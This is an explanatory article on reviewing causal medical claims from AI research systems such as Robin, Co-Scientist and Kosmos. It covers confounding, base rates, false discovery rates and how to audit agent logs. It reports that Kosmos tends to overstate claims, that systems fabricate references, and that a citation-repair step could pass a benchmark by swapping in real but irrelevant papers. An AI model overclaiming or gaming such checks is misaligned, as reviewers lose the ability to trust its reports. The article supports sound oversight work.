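# Reviewing causal medical claims proposed by AI when the truth arrives late or never

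## Causal medical claims, the AI systems that make them, and why the answer comes late

A causal medical claim is a statement that changing one thing, such as taking a drug, would change a health outcome. Examples are "smoking causes lung cancer" and "this blood pressure drug lowers the risk of dementia". Until recently such claims came from doctors, laboratory scientists and epidemiologists (researchers who study patterns of disease in populations), roughly as fast as people could read papers and analyse data. AI systems now propose them too, faster than anyone can run the trials that would settle them. Someone still has to review each claim before it leads to laboratory funding, a clinical trial or a change in what doctors prescribe, usually without a known answer to check it against.

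### Association and cause

Two things are associated when they occur together more often or less often than they would by chance. A causal claim goes further by predicting what would happen if somebody intervened.

Suppose a vitamin pill has no effect on heart attacks, while exercise halves the risk. Of 1,000 people who exercise, 5% will have a heart attack over the next decade, compared with 10% of 1,000 people who don't. People who exercise also tend to like vitamins, so 800 of them take the pill, compared with 200 of the others. The 1,000 pill takers will have 60 heart attacks, 40 among the exercisers and 20 among the rest. The 1,000 people who skip the pill will have 90, 10 among the exercisers and 80 among the rest. The pill appears to prevent a third of heart attacks only because the people who take it are more likely to exercise.

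Epidemiologists call this confounding, which occurs when a common cause of the treatment and the outcome (here, exercise) produces a misleading association between them. It is a persistent problem in observational studies, which record what people did and what happened to them without assigning treatments. An analyst who knows which patients exercise can compare exercisers who take the pill with exercisers who don't. The apparent effect then vanishes, because 5% of both groups have heart attacks. But this method works only for common causes that somebody recorded, and health records that cover prescriptions and diagnoses well are much worse on diet, exercise, schooling, or a doctor's unspoken impression that a patient is getting frail.

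A randomized trial deals with this by using chance to assign the treatment. If a coin toss decides who gets the pill, about 500 exercisers and 500 others land in each group, each group has about 75 heart attacks, and the false effect disappears. This works even if nobody measures exercise or thinks of it. Participants can still drop out or stop taking the pill, but doctors generally treat a good trial as the answer because chance decided who got the treatment.

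Most submissions to a reviewer will include a hazard ratio and a p-value. The hazard ratio is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in another. If 8 in every 1,000 drug users develop a disease each year, and 10 in every 1,000 people in the comparison group do, the hazard ratio is 0.80, a rate 20% lower. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if chance alone were at work. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the claim is false, though people often read it that way. It also accounts only for chance, so the useless vitamin pill, with 60 heart attacks against 90 in two groups of 1,000, gets a p-value of about 0.01, and a larger study would push it lower still.

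### The systems a reviewer will meet

Some AI systems reason mainly from the published literature, connecting findings that nobody had put together. Others mine a dataset for patterns. The system in *Kosmos* (2025) alternates between searching the literature and analyzing a dataset. *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*, published by OpenAI in October 2026, describes agents working in parallel on measurements from millions of brain cells. The US health department's tool for generating hypotheses about vaccine injuries also starts from a database. Other systems automate an established causal method, such as Mendelian randomization, which uses inherited genetic variants as a stand-in for random assignment, and apply it to far more questions than a human team would attempt. In practice these approaches mix, but it helps to know which one a claim mainly relies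 on, because the likely errors differ. A literature system repeats the mistakes of the papers it draws on, a data-mining system can find patterns that are due to chance, and an automated method applies the same assumptions to every question whether or not they fit.

The journal Nature published papers on two literature-based systems on 19 May 2026, Co-Scientist from Google DeepMind and Robin from FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco. Each system consists of several "agents", which are copies of a language model with separate tasks and access to tools such as search engines.

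Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) describes the procedure. A scientist supplies a research goal, and a supervisor agent divides it into tasks. One agent drafts hypotheses from the literature, while another groups similar drafts to keep the collection varied. A reviewing agent then criticises each draft for correctness, quality and novelty. In what the company calls a tournament of ideas, a ranking agent pairs hypotheses, generates a debate over each pair, and updates each hypothesis's score, much as chess federations update players' ratings after a game. Another agent refines and combines the top-ranked hypotheses, and a last one collects the lessons of the debates and writes a proposal for the scientist. The cycle can repeat many times. Most of the computation goes into checking hypotheses against papers and databases.

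That is a serious filter, and probably a better one than most tired humans would apply to their own ideas. But the cycle includes no new measurements of the world. A hypothesis wins if a language model judges it the best supported and best argued, given what people have already published.

Co-Scientist proposed approved drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts picked the most promising proposals, and new laboratory tests then confirmed activity against the cancer in three of the five drugs tested, according to *Eye on AI* (2026), a report from the American Association for Cancer Research. With only five drugs, the 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. That rate is also for the system and the experts together. Judging the system's contribution would require knowing how five drugs chosen by the same experts without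 it would have done.

These were also tests on cell lines, which here means cancer cells grown in a dish. The Co-Scientist researchers accept that the drugs would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical assessment, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Robin, step by step

More detail is public about Robin. In *Robin*, the preprint that preceded the Nature paper, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. A literature agent called Crow reviewed 151 papers, from which Robin listed ten possible disease mechanisms and a laboratory test for each. A language model then judged these proposals in pairs and ranked first a proposal to strengthen phagocytosis, the process by which cells at the back of the eye swallow and clear debris.

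Crow then reviewed about 400 papers on that process and on treatments for the disease, and Robin proposed 30 existing drugs. Another agent, Falcon, wrote a report on each. The judge compared 300 of the 435 possible pairs, chosen at random, and a statistical model turned the wins and losses into a ranking. Human researchers tested the top-ranked drugs on cultured retinal cells, using fluorescent beads instead of the debris Robin had suggested because beads were available. A data-analysis agent, Finch, processed the measurements and found that a compound called Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. Robin proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity, then a new list of drugs. The researchers tested ten of those, and the best was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug already used in Japan.

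Ghareeb and colleagues name the strongest drug in each round but don't report how many candidates passed overall. The number tested is also unclear. Their text gives five candidates for the first round, whereas FutureHouse's own account, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives ten. The preprint's list of drugs and doses contains 21 compounds, which fits ten better, since ten candidates in the first round, one of them a pair of compounds, and ten more in the second would make 21. The discrepancy doesn't affect the claims about ripasudil, but calculating a hit rate requires the number tested, and even in this well-documented project an outsider has to work that out from a table of concentrations.

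Both Robin and human experts influenced which candidates were tested. The scientists took the first batch from the top of Robin's ranking, though AACR reports that the tests relied on experts' judgment of which hypotheses were most feasible. Expert judgment had also shaped the ranking. Specialists had compared pairs of Robin's candidates by hand, and a language model had turned their choices into instructions for the judge. The judge's top ten then shared 7.25 drugs, on average, with the experts' top ten. Given the same pair again, the judge repeated its choice 88% of the time and the experts 61%. The judge therefore applies the experts' preferences more consistently than they do, but its agreement with them doesn't show whether they were right about the drugs.

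Finch calculated that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, while a human analyst working from the same experiment got 1.75-fold. Both analyses showed an increase, which is what mattered for choosing the next experiment, but a reviewer who saw only Finch's figure would have had an estimate more than four times the human analyst's.

In a May 2026 update, FutureHouse reported further validation in primary human retinal cells, which come from donors rather than from a long-established laboratory cell line. It also reported a second candidate, KL001, an experimental drug not yet given to humans.

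The researchers assigned the drug to some wells and not to others, so this was a proper experiment within the dish, and it gives decent evidence for the causal claim that ripasudil makes these cells swallow more beads. Patients care about a different claim, that ripasudil slows the loss of sight. Getting from the first claim to the second requires several more causal claims, including that the drug acts similarly in a living eye and that clearing debris faster slows the disease, and the dish experiment provides no evidence for those.

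### A system that starts from data

OpenScientist, an open-source system, is closer to the data-mining end. A scientist defines a question, and the system searches the literature, forms hypotheses, runs the analyses and reports what it finds. In *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* (Nature Medicine, 16 November 2026), Roberts, Abrams and colleagues had experts judge it on five case studies. By the researchers' own estimate, it did in minutes what would take people months. In one case study, which was blinded and followed a plan fixed in advance, its results agreed with those of an independent human analyst. In another, it generated hypotheses about multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. These held up in a separate group of patients, and the signal was weaker in randomized controls.

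Those checks are good, and better than many human teams run, but they mostly establish that a pattern is real and that someone else would find it too. A pattern can be real without being causal. In the earlier preprint, *OpenScientist* (2026), the system identified a form of the tau protein as the best predictor of whether a brain scan would show amyloid, the protein deposits typical of Alzheimer's disease. That is valuable for diagnosis, but it doesn't show that lowering the level of that form of tau would clear the deposits, because the level could predict the deposits without causing them.

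### Why the answer comes late, or never

Robin's experiment exposed cells to the drug for one hour and to the beads for three more. AACR reports the FutureHouse team's estimate that the system cut the work of reaching a testable experiment from more than 300 hours to under two. But macular degeneration develops over years, and computing cannot shorten that time.

In mathematics, by contrast, an AI system can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a proof assistant, a program that checks every step mechanically, will accept or reject it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, treats this as the purest case of a claim that comes with its own check. It places Robin in the middle, with a stronger check than software-only systems have, because a laboratory result can contradict it. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven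 Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) explains that when checks are fast and automatic, a system can generate enormous numbers of candidate solutions and keep the ones that pass. This has improved bounds on problems that had stood for decades. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Using the same strategy on health records, with "p below 0.05" in place of the proof assistant, would let through far more false claims.

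Four factors delay the answer to a causal medical claim, and they compound. One is the latency of disease. For example, the brain changes behind dementia begin many years before the symptoms, so a prevention trial has to recruit people who are still well and then wait.

Another is that most outcomes are rare in any given year. A standard formula, due to the statistician David Schoenfeld, gives the number of people who must develop the disease during a trial before the trial can reliably detect a given hazard ratio. With two equal groups, the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, it is

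4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 0.80)² ≈ 630

for a hazard ratio of 0.80. If 1% of untreated participants develop the disease each year, collecting 630 cases takes about 70,000 person-years, for instance 14,000 people followed for five years with nobody dropping out. If the outcome strikes one person in 10,000 each year, the trial needs seven million person-years, and nobody is going to run it.

These numbers make a large trial expensive, so it needs a sponsor with a reason to pay. A company with a patented drug has that reason, but the old drugs that repurposing systems tend to propose have no such sponsor because any manufacturer can copy them.

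The last obstacle is ethical. Researchers may not assign people to smoke, pregnant women to drink alcohol, or children to live with lead paint. A decisive trial of exposures like these will never exist, so every judgment about them will rest on indirect evidence.

Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, shows how long the wait can be even when nearly everything is favourable. Insilico Medicine discovered it with generative AI, here meaning models that design new molecules. The disease is serious, the company has a strong incentive to fund trials, and assigning patients to treatments at random poses no special ethical problem. According to the company's announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3*, the first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026 in a Phase 3 trial, the large comparison that regulators normally want before they approve a drug. The lead investigator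 expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Insilico calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. If so, no such drug has a Phase 3 result as of December 2026, and reviewers of similar proposals have no finished cases to learn from.

AI safety researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise AI work they could not reliably evaluate unaided. These methods are hard to test on causal medical claims, because a reviewer who follows every step of the analysis may still wait years to find out whether the conclusion was right, or may never find out.

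### The drug D example

In an invented example, an AI agent uses a large collection of health records to test 1,000 drug–disease pairs. For each pair, it checks whether people who take the drug develop the disease at a different rate, and it submits the 65 pairs with a p-value below 0.05. One of the 65 concerns drug D, a common blood pressure drug. Its users have a hazard ratio for dementia of 0.80, with a 95% interval from 0.70 to 0.91 and a p-value of 0.0009. The agent claims that drug D lowers the risk of dementia.

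The 95% interval is the range of hazard ratios that fit the data reasonably well if chance is the only source of error. A reviewer can check it against the p-value in a minute. Statisticians do this arithmetic on the logarithmic scale, where the interval runs from −0.357 to −0.094, so its half-width is 0.131. Dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of 0.067. The estimate itself, ln 0.80, is −0.223, which is 3.3 standard errors below zero and gives a p-value of about 0.0009. The interval and p-value are therefore consistent, which rules out a typing error but little else. The small p-value adds no evidence beyond the interval, since both are calculated from the estimate and its standard error.

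In the records, people who took drug D received a dementia diagnosis at a rate 20% lower than the comparison group. This is an association, while the causal claim is about what would have happened to the same people without the drug, which nobody observed. Drug D may protect the brain. Doctors may also prescribe it more often to patients who were already at lower risk, as with the exercisers and their vitamins, or this may be one of the pairs that show a lower rate by chance. A trial could distinguish between these explanations, but it would need around 630 cases of dementia and many years, and no company has much reason to pay for it because drug D is cheap and widely copied. The reviewer has to decide now whether the claim deserves more time, with 64 others waiting.

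## How often past claims from observational studies held up

Before reading the analysis behind drug D, a reviewer can ask how often claims from observational studies have turned out to be true. Epidemiologists have made thousands of these claims, and the few that were later tested in large randomized trials held up poorly. But those few were unusual, and in broader comparisons observational studies and trials agree quite well on average, so the reviewer has to decide which record applies to drug D.

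### Three reversals

US prescriptions for hormone therapy after menopause rose from 13.6 million in 1982 to 31.7 million in 1992. Doctors prescribed it for hot flushes and bone loss, and because observational studies had linked it to less heart disease. In the Nurses' Health Study, women on hormones had 44% fewer coronary events (Ioannidis 2005, *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*). By 1998 researchers had enough studies to pool, and *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* gives the combined relative risk of heart disease as 0.66 for estrogen with progestin (95% interval 0.53 to 0.84).

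The Women's Health Initiative then tested the combination in a randomized trial of 16,608 women aged 50 to 79. *Risks and benefits of estrogen plus progestin in healthy postmenopausal women* (2002) reports a hazard ratio of 1.29 for coronary heart disease, with an interval from 1.02 to 1.63, so the women on hormones had more heart disease. This interval doesn't overlap the earlier one. The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of 5.2 years.

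Women who chose hormones may have been richer and more careful of their health, which would confound the comparison. But Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, found that much of the disagreement had another source. They reanalyzed the nurses' data as a series of imitation trials. Each trial compared women who were just starting hormones with women who weren't, and kept every woman in her original group whatever she did later. The hazard ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 for the whole follow-up. Both intervals include 1, so neither figure establishes harm, but the large benefit disappeared when the same data were analyzed this way.

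Earlier analyses had started with women who were already taking hormones. *Incident Exposures, Prevalent Exposures, and Causal Inference* explains why this is misleading. Hormones raise the risk of a heart attack in the first years of use, and the hazard ratio then falls. Most current users were past those years when follow-up began, so the analyses missed the early heart attacks.

Time since menopause seems to matter too. Hernán and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 0.84 for women within ten years of menopause and 1.12 for the rest, although the difference could be chance (p = 0.08). They conclude that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain why the nurses' data and the trial differed. Mass General Brigham's *Hormone Therapy Found Safe for the Hearts of Women Below Age 60* describes a later analysis of the Women's Health Initiative trials. It found the treatment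 safe for the hearts of women aged 50 to 59 with troublesome symptoms, but the researchers advised against starting it after 70. Doctors had read the nurses' study and the trial as answers to one question, but the two covered different women at different times after starting treatment, so it is too simple to say that the trial proved the nurses' study wrong.

The second reversal concerns beta-carotene, the orange pigment in carrots. People who ate more of it, or had more in their blood, got less lung cancer. Among residents of Washington County, Maryland, who gave blood in 1974, those with the lowest levels later had about four times the odds of squamous-cell lung cancer as those with the highest, even though the researchers had matched patients and controls on smoking. Two large trials then gave beta-carotene pills to people at high risk. In ATBC, with 29,133 male smokers in Finland, the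 men who took beta-carotene had 18% more lung cancer. In CARET, with 18,314 American smokers, former smokers and asbestos workers, those who took it together with retinol, a form of vitamin A, had 28% more. The results may have differed because people who eat a lot of vegetables differ from other people in many ways, and because taking a high-dose pill is different from eating beta-carotene in food.

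The evidence for vitamin E looked even stronger. Two cohort studies (studies that follow a group of people over time) published results in 1993, one on 39,910 men and the other on 87,245 women. In both, the people who got the most vitamin E had about a third less coronary disease than those who got the least. A randomized trial of 2,002 heart patients then found that vitamin E reduced heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths by 47%. Ioannidis contrasts these three studies with a trial of 9,541 people that found no benefit, with a relative risk of 1.05 for cardiovascular death and 1.02 for heart attack. A reviewer in the late 1990s who trusted the three positive studies, one of them randomized, would have been wrong.

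### Counting the failures

Ioannidis selected studies by a fixed rule rather than picking examples. He took the clinical studies of treatments and preventive measures that leading journals had published between 1990 and 2003 and that had collected more than 1,000 citations. There were 49, and 45 of them claimed that the intervention worked. He then looked for other research on the same question with a comparable or larger sample, or a better controlled design. This research contradicted seven of the 45 claims. For another seven it found a weaker effect, usually a benefit that was at most half the original, short-lived, or limited to certain patients. It confirmed 20, and the remaining 11 had gone largely unchallenged.

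Nine of the 39 randomized trials failed in one of these ways, compared with five of the six nonrandomized studies. The second figure, which people often quote, rests on so few studies that the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 36% to nearly 100%. Three of the five failures are the hormone and vitamin E cohorts described above, and two of those used the same group of nurses. Another is a report on nine patients who inhaled nitric oxide for lung failure, which has little in common with an analysis of health records. The last is a cohort study of flavonoids, compounds found in tea and fruit. It followed 805 people and found a 68% reduction in coronary disease, while later cohorts with more than 100,000 people still found a reduction, but of only 20%.

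Young and Karr (2011) searched for observational claims that trials had later tested, and found 52 of them in 12 articles. According to a summary from the US National Institute of Statistical Sciences, the trials confirmed none of the 52 in the direction claimed. In five cases the trial found a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction. If none of the treatments did anything, chance would produce only one or two such results, so a few of the treatments probably did harm.

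None of the 52 claims Young and Karr checked held up in trials. That is a terrible result, but the failures aren't independent, because claims from the same article often share participants and methods. Young and Karr also didn't choose the claims at random, and they counted a claim as failed even if the trial was too small to detect a modest but real benefit.

### Why other reviews find close agreement

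Other researchers collect observational studies and trials on the same question, whatever the results, and divide one estimate by the other, so a ratio of 1 means perfect agreement. *Randomized controlled trials*, an article on vascular surgery, reports that a 2014 review by Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, covered 228 conditions and found little evidence of a difference. A 2024 update of that review and a 2021 comparison of nutrition studies in the BMJ both put the average gap below 10%. For drugs, *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* found no significant average difference, but substantial variation from study to study.

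That variation is a problem for reviewers. *Evaluating agreement between individual nutrition randomised controlled trials and cohort studies* matched 54 trials with cohort studies and found an average ratio of 1.00 between their estimates. Yet the trial and the cohort pointed in the same direction in only 32 of the 54 pairs. The prediction interval, the range where the ratio for a new pair should usually fall, ran from 0.64 to 1.56. If drug D's hazard ratio of 0.80 were as reliable as these nutrition results, the effect in a trial could lie anywhere from 0.51, a large benefit, to 1.25, a clear harm.

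Average agreement shows that observational studies don't lean consistently in one direction, but a reviewer can't use it to judge how far to trust a single study. Large errors can cancel out across studies, just as a thermometer that reads ten degrees too high on half the days and ten degrees too low on the others is accurate on average but useless for deciding whether to wear a coat.

How the claims were chosen explains many of the other failures. A study gets 1,000 citations or leads to a large trial partly because its estimate is striking, and striking estimates tend to be partly due to luck or bias. Card and Srivastava (2014), in a summary of the research on false findings, describe a study by Schoenfeld and Ioannidis that took 50 ingredients from a cookbook and found at least one study linking 40 of them to cancer. The individual studies reported larger effects than the meta-analyses,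 which reduce the influence of lucky results by pooling many studies.

Reviews that compare the results of observational studies and trials also have a selection problem. *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions* covers 346 clinical questions, but only ones where earlier researchers had thought it reasonable to combine both kinds of study in one analysis. That may leave out observational studies that no one would consider pooling with a trial.

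The two groups also score results differently. Suppose a cohort study finds a hazard ratio of 0.85 and a trial finds 0.92, with a confidence interval that includes 1. Young and Karr would count the claim as failed, while a comparison of the ratios would put the two studies about 8% apart.

The claim about Drug D reached the reviewer because its p-value was among the lowest of 1,000. It therefore resembles a highly cited claim more than a typical pair in an agreement review, and the reviewer should expect the estimated effect to shrink if the drug is studied again.

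### From base rate to the share of claims that are true

None of these counts gives the odds for drug D directly, but the arithmetic behind them is short. It needs three quantities. The base rate is the share of the tested claims that are true, before anyone looks at the results. Power is the chance that a test detects an effect that exists. The threshold is the p-value below which the agent reports a finding, and so also the chance that a true null gets through. Then

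share of positives that are true = (base rate × power) ÷ (base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × threshold)

Suppose 20 of the agent's 1,000 drug–disease pairs are real effects and each test has 80% power. The agent finds 16 of the 20. Of the other 980 pairs, 5%, or 49, pass the threshold by chance. The agent therefore submits 65 pairs, of which 16, or 25%, are true. The false discovery rate, meaning the expected share of false claims among those declared positive, is 75%, even though every test was run correctly and used the conventional threshold.

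The same calculation is easier to reuse when written as odds. Before the test, the odds that a pair is real are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A positive result is 16 times as probable for a real effect as for a null one (0.80 ÷ 0.05), so the odds become 16 to 49. The 16 is the evidence ratio, which is the probability of a finding if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

So far, chance is the only source of error. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) adds a term for bias, meaning anything in the design, data, analysis or reporting that produces a finding where there shouldn't be one. He assumes that bias turns a fixed share of would-be negative results into positives, whether or not the effect is real. If that share is 10%, the agent's positives now also include 0.4 of the four real effects it had missed and 93 of the 931 nulls it had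 correctly rejected. Roughly 10% of its positives are then true (16.4 of about 158), and the evidence ratio drops from 16 to below 6.

Since the base rate in this example is an assumption, a reviewer should see how much depends on it:

| Real effects among 1,000 pairs | Share of positives that are true, no bias | Share that are true, 10% bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 3% |
| 20 | 25% | 10% |
| 100 | 64% | 39% |

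The number of positives isn't enough to tell which row applies. If no drug affected any disease, the agent would still get about 50 positives by chance, and bias in fewer than 2% of the remaining analyses would bring the total to 65.

### The argument over "most published findings are false"

Ioannidis applied this arithmetic to several kinds of research. He estimated that findings from good, adequately powered randomized trials are true about 85% of the time if half the treatments tested work. His estimate was about 20% for well-powered exploratory epidemiology with one real relationship for every ten false ones, and close to zero for searches in which false relationships outnumber real ones 1,000 to one. Genetics offers some support for the low estimates. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between genes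 and common diseases. Of the 166 links studied at least three times, only six replicated consistently.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique of Ioannidis's paper, accept that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but object that his supposed proof is partly circular. In his examples, the only designs whose findings end up with more than a 50% chance of being true are those he had given at least a 50% chance at the start. They blame two of his assumptions. He treats every significant result alike, so that p = 0.001 counts for no more than p = 0.049, and his bias term removes most of the evidence a study could provide.

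Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any p-value, and that almost half of the positive findings in recent observational studies had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 anyway. He argued that even without bias, most findings outside large trials would probably have less than a 50% chance of being true. He also pointed to his count of highly cited studies as evidence that the model matches experience, but this support is weak because the count contains so few nonrandomized studies.

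Drug D's p-value is 0.0009. If chance were the only problem, about six of the 20 real pairs would have a p-value that low, and only about one of the 980 null pairs. Most such pairs would be real, so Goodman and Greenland are right that using only the verdict "significant" throws away information. But when there is bias, Ioannidis gives a ceiling on the share of findings that are true, however small the p-value. The ceiling is R ÷ (R + u), where R is the starting odds and u is the share of otherwise negative results that bias turns positive. With odds of 1 to 49 and 10% bias, it is 17%.

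The right calculation to believe depends on the kind of bias. An analyst who tries different definitions until one works will usually stop soon after p drops below 0.05 and will rarely reach 0.0009, so the ceiling is far too pessimistic for that kind of bias. Confounding is different because more data only push the p-value lower, as with the vitamin pill. Confounding is the greater worry for a claim from health records, so the low p-value should reassure the reviewer only a little.

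Goodman and Greenland also disagreed with Ioannidis about "hot" fields, where many teams study the same question. Ioannidis had argued that findings in these fields are less likely to be true. Goodman and Greenland answered that more studies produce more false positives in total, but not a higher proportion of them. Ioannidis replied that his formula was about the chance that at least one of several teams reports a positive result. Both points are correct, and which one matters in practice depends on whether the teams that found nothing report it. If ten teams tested drug D's batch on independent data and the reviewer heard only about pairs that at least one team had found positive, about 5% of those pairs would be real.

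Jager and Leek (2014), in *An estimate of the science-wise false discovery rate*, tried to use data rather than assumptions to estimate what share of published findings are false. They collected p-values from the abstracts of 77,430 papers in five leading journals. P-values below 0.05 should spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 when there is no effect and bunch near zero when there is one. They fitted a mixture of the two patterns and estimated that 14% of the reported findings were false discoveries. The estimate was 11% for the *American Journal of Epidemiology*, which publishes mostly observational work.

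The method behind the 11% estimate assumes that p-values spread evenly when the null hypothesis holds, so it counts the very small p-values that confounding produces as real discoveries. It would have counted the vitamin E cohort findings as real, for example. The estimate therefore doesn't show that 89% of epidemiologists' causal claims were true. Jager and Leek acknowledge that unmeasured confounders could distort their estimate, and in their simulations the method's estimates were too low when researchers ran 20 tests and reported only the best result. Ioannidis raised the same problem with confounding in a 2014 reply, and added that trials and systematic reviews made up about half of Jager and Leek's sample but only about 4% of the medical literature.

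Schimmack and Bartoš put the false discovery risk for trials at 13% in *Estimating the false discovery risk of (randomized) clinical trials in medical journals* (2023), using a method that allows for journals' preference for significant results. That is believable for trials, where random assignment deals with confounding. Both estimates are too narrow as a starting point for drug D, because they cover only how often a finding is due to chance. The reviewer needs to know how often an association that is not due to chance is causal.

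### Do human base rates apply to AI claims?

Nobody has a long record of AI-generated causal claims that trials have settled, so reviewers have to rely on the record of human claims. That record probably overstates how often AI claims will hold up, because an epidemiologist who spends a year on one question usually has some reason to expect an effect, while an agent can test every pair of variables in a database without one. Ioannidis argued in 2005 that findings are less likely to be true when researchers test more relationships and select them less carefully, or when they have more freedom in how they analyse the data. Agents make it easy to test many relationships and to analyse the data in many ways, as the recent surge of formulaic papers based on NHANES, a US health survey, suggests.

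Systems that start from the literature have a further difficulty because scientists go on citing claims after trials have refuted them. Tatsioni (2007) traced how papers kept defending vitamin E for the heart, and examined the same pattern with beta-carotene for cancer and estrogen for Alzheimer's disease. A system that counts supportive papers would find many for each of these three claims.

However, the human record dates largely from the 1980s and 1990s, and epidemiologists have since learned to avoid some of its errors, such as starting with people already taking the drug. RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that imitates drug trials using insurance data, uses these improved methods, and an agent can apply the same designs to every question. It can also filter out implausible claims before testing, which raises the share of tested claims that are true, and keep a complete list of its tests. No such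 list exists for human science, so Jager and Leek had to work from published p-values. Ioannidis also blamed some of the bias on researchers' careers and financial interests. Although an agent has no career, the company selling it has an interest in impressive discoveries.

Unmeasured confounders can bias an analysis whether a person or an AI agent runs it. It therefore makes more sense to choose a base rate by the data and study design than by whether the author is a person, and to lower it if the search was wide and poorly filtered. The claim about drug D comes from routine health records and an unfiltered search of 1,000 pairs, so a reviewer who knows nothing else about the analysis should start nearer 10% than 25%.

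## Reconstructing how the system reached its claim

The low starting figure for drug D assumes a search of 1,000 pairs, and the reviewer knows about the 1,000 only because the agent disclosed them. If the agent had submitted drug D alone, with the same hazard ratio and p-value, the claim would have looked like the answer to one well-chosen question. Before judging the study design, a reviewer therefore needs to find out what the system did between the first prompt and the final report. The procedure is:

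1. Obtain the full log, with the prompts, data, code and literature searches, including any runs that people abandoned or restarted.
2. Split the report into single statements, each of which could be true or false by itself.
3. Trace each statement to a calculation, a published source or an inference.
4. Rerun the code and compare the numbers.
5. Count every analysis in the log, including those that led nowhere.

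Suppose the agent's report reads "Consistent with earlier studies, drug D lowers the risk of dementia by 20%." This sentence makes at least three claims. One is that users of the drug had a 20% lower rate of dementia, which the reviewer can check by rerunning the code. Another is that earlier studies found the same, which the reviewer can look up. A third is that the drug caused the difference, which is an inference that nothing in the log can confirm.

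### Which statements tend to be wrong

Kosmos, which combines literature searches with data analysis, links every statement in its reports to a paper or a piece of code, which makes tracing quick. To measure its accuracy, the developers asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the linked code or papers. The scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature. According to *Kosmos*, they marked 79.4% of the statements as supported, including 85.5% of those from data analysis, 82.1% of those from the literature, and 57.9% of the interpretations that combined the two.

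Those percentages correspond to 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19 statements. With only 19 interpretations, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from about a third to 80%, but they are probably less accurate than the other statements. Causal claims are nearly always interpretations, so a reviewer should expect accuracy closer to 58% than to the 79% in the abstract. The 58% is only the share of interpretations that experts could support at the time, and no trial had tested them.

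The developers report that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong. They suspect that its interpretations fail because it treats statistically significant results as scientifically valuable. Each story in its reports contains about 25 claims, so at the overall accuracy rate about five of them would be wrong. A wrong figure for the size of a dataset may be harmless, but one bad inference in the middle of the argument can ruin it.

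Rerunning the code catches invented numbers and programming mistakes. Having someone write fresh code for the analysis can also catch discrepancies like the one over ripasudil, where the AI agent's estimate was four times the human analyst's. But a successful rerun is weaker evidence than it looks. One Kosmos discovery concerned a score that combined ten proteins in brain cells from people with Alzheimer's disease. The score fell as the disease progressed, and the fall became 3.47 times steeper after a certain point. The developers had their data-analysis agent test this claim five times on the same data, and every test supported it. Their prompt named the ten proteins and the turning point, so the reruns couldn't show how many other scores and turning points Kosmos might have tried. The developers also found a decline in the score in a separate dataset, which is much better evidence.

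### Checking the citations

Language models sometimes invent references. Shi's *Citation Hallucination Determines Success* tested six AI research systems on MedResearchBench, a 2026 benchmark of three epidemiology tasks that use data from NHANES, the US health survey. Between 2.9% and 36.8% of each system's references were fabricated. A public review of the preprint recalculated the lowest figure as 4.1%, or two bad references out of 49.

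Shi then added a step to find and repair bad references, and the best system's citation score rose from 40.0 to 90.9. The public review objected that the benchmark checks only whether a reference exists in a standard index. A repair step could therefore replace an invented paper with a real but irrelevant one and still earn a high score. Reviewers should run the existence check, which a program can do in seconds. Someone then has to open each important source and find the result that the report attributes to it. The Kosmos experts disputed five of the 28 statements drawn from the literature, even though Kosmos cites papers its agents have retrieved.

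### Is the claim new?

Novelty needs a separate check from truth, because a true claim may already be known. A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard this check can be. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's AI model, Claude, had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system, whose function is still unknown, includes a long array of repeated DNA that resembles part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence that scientists adapted for editing genes. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours, collected more than 200,000 enzymes of one type, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

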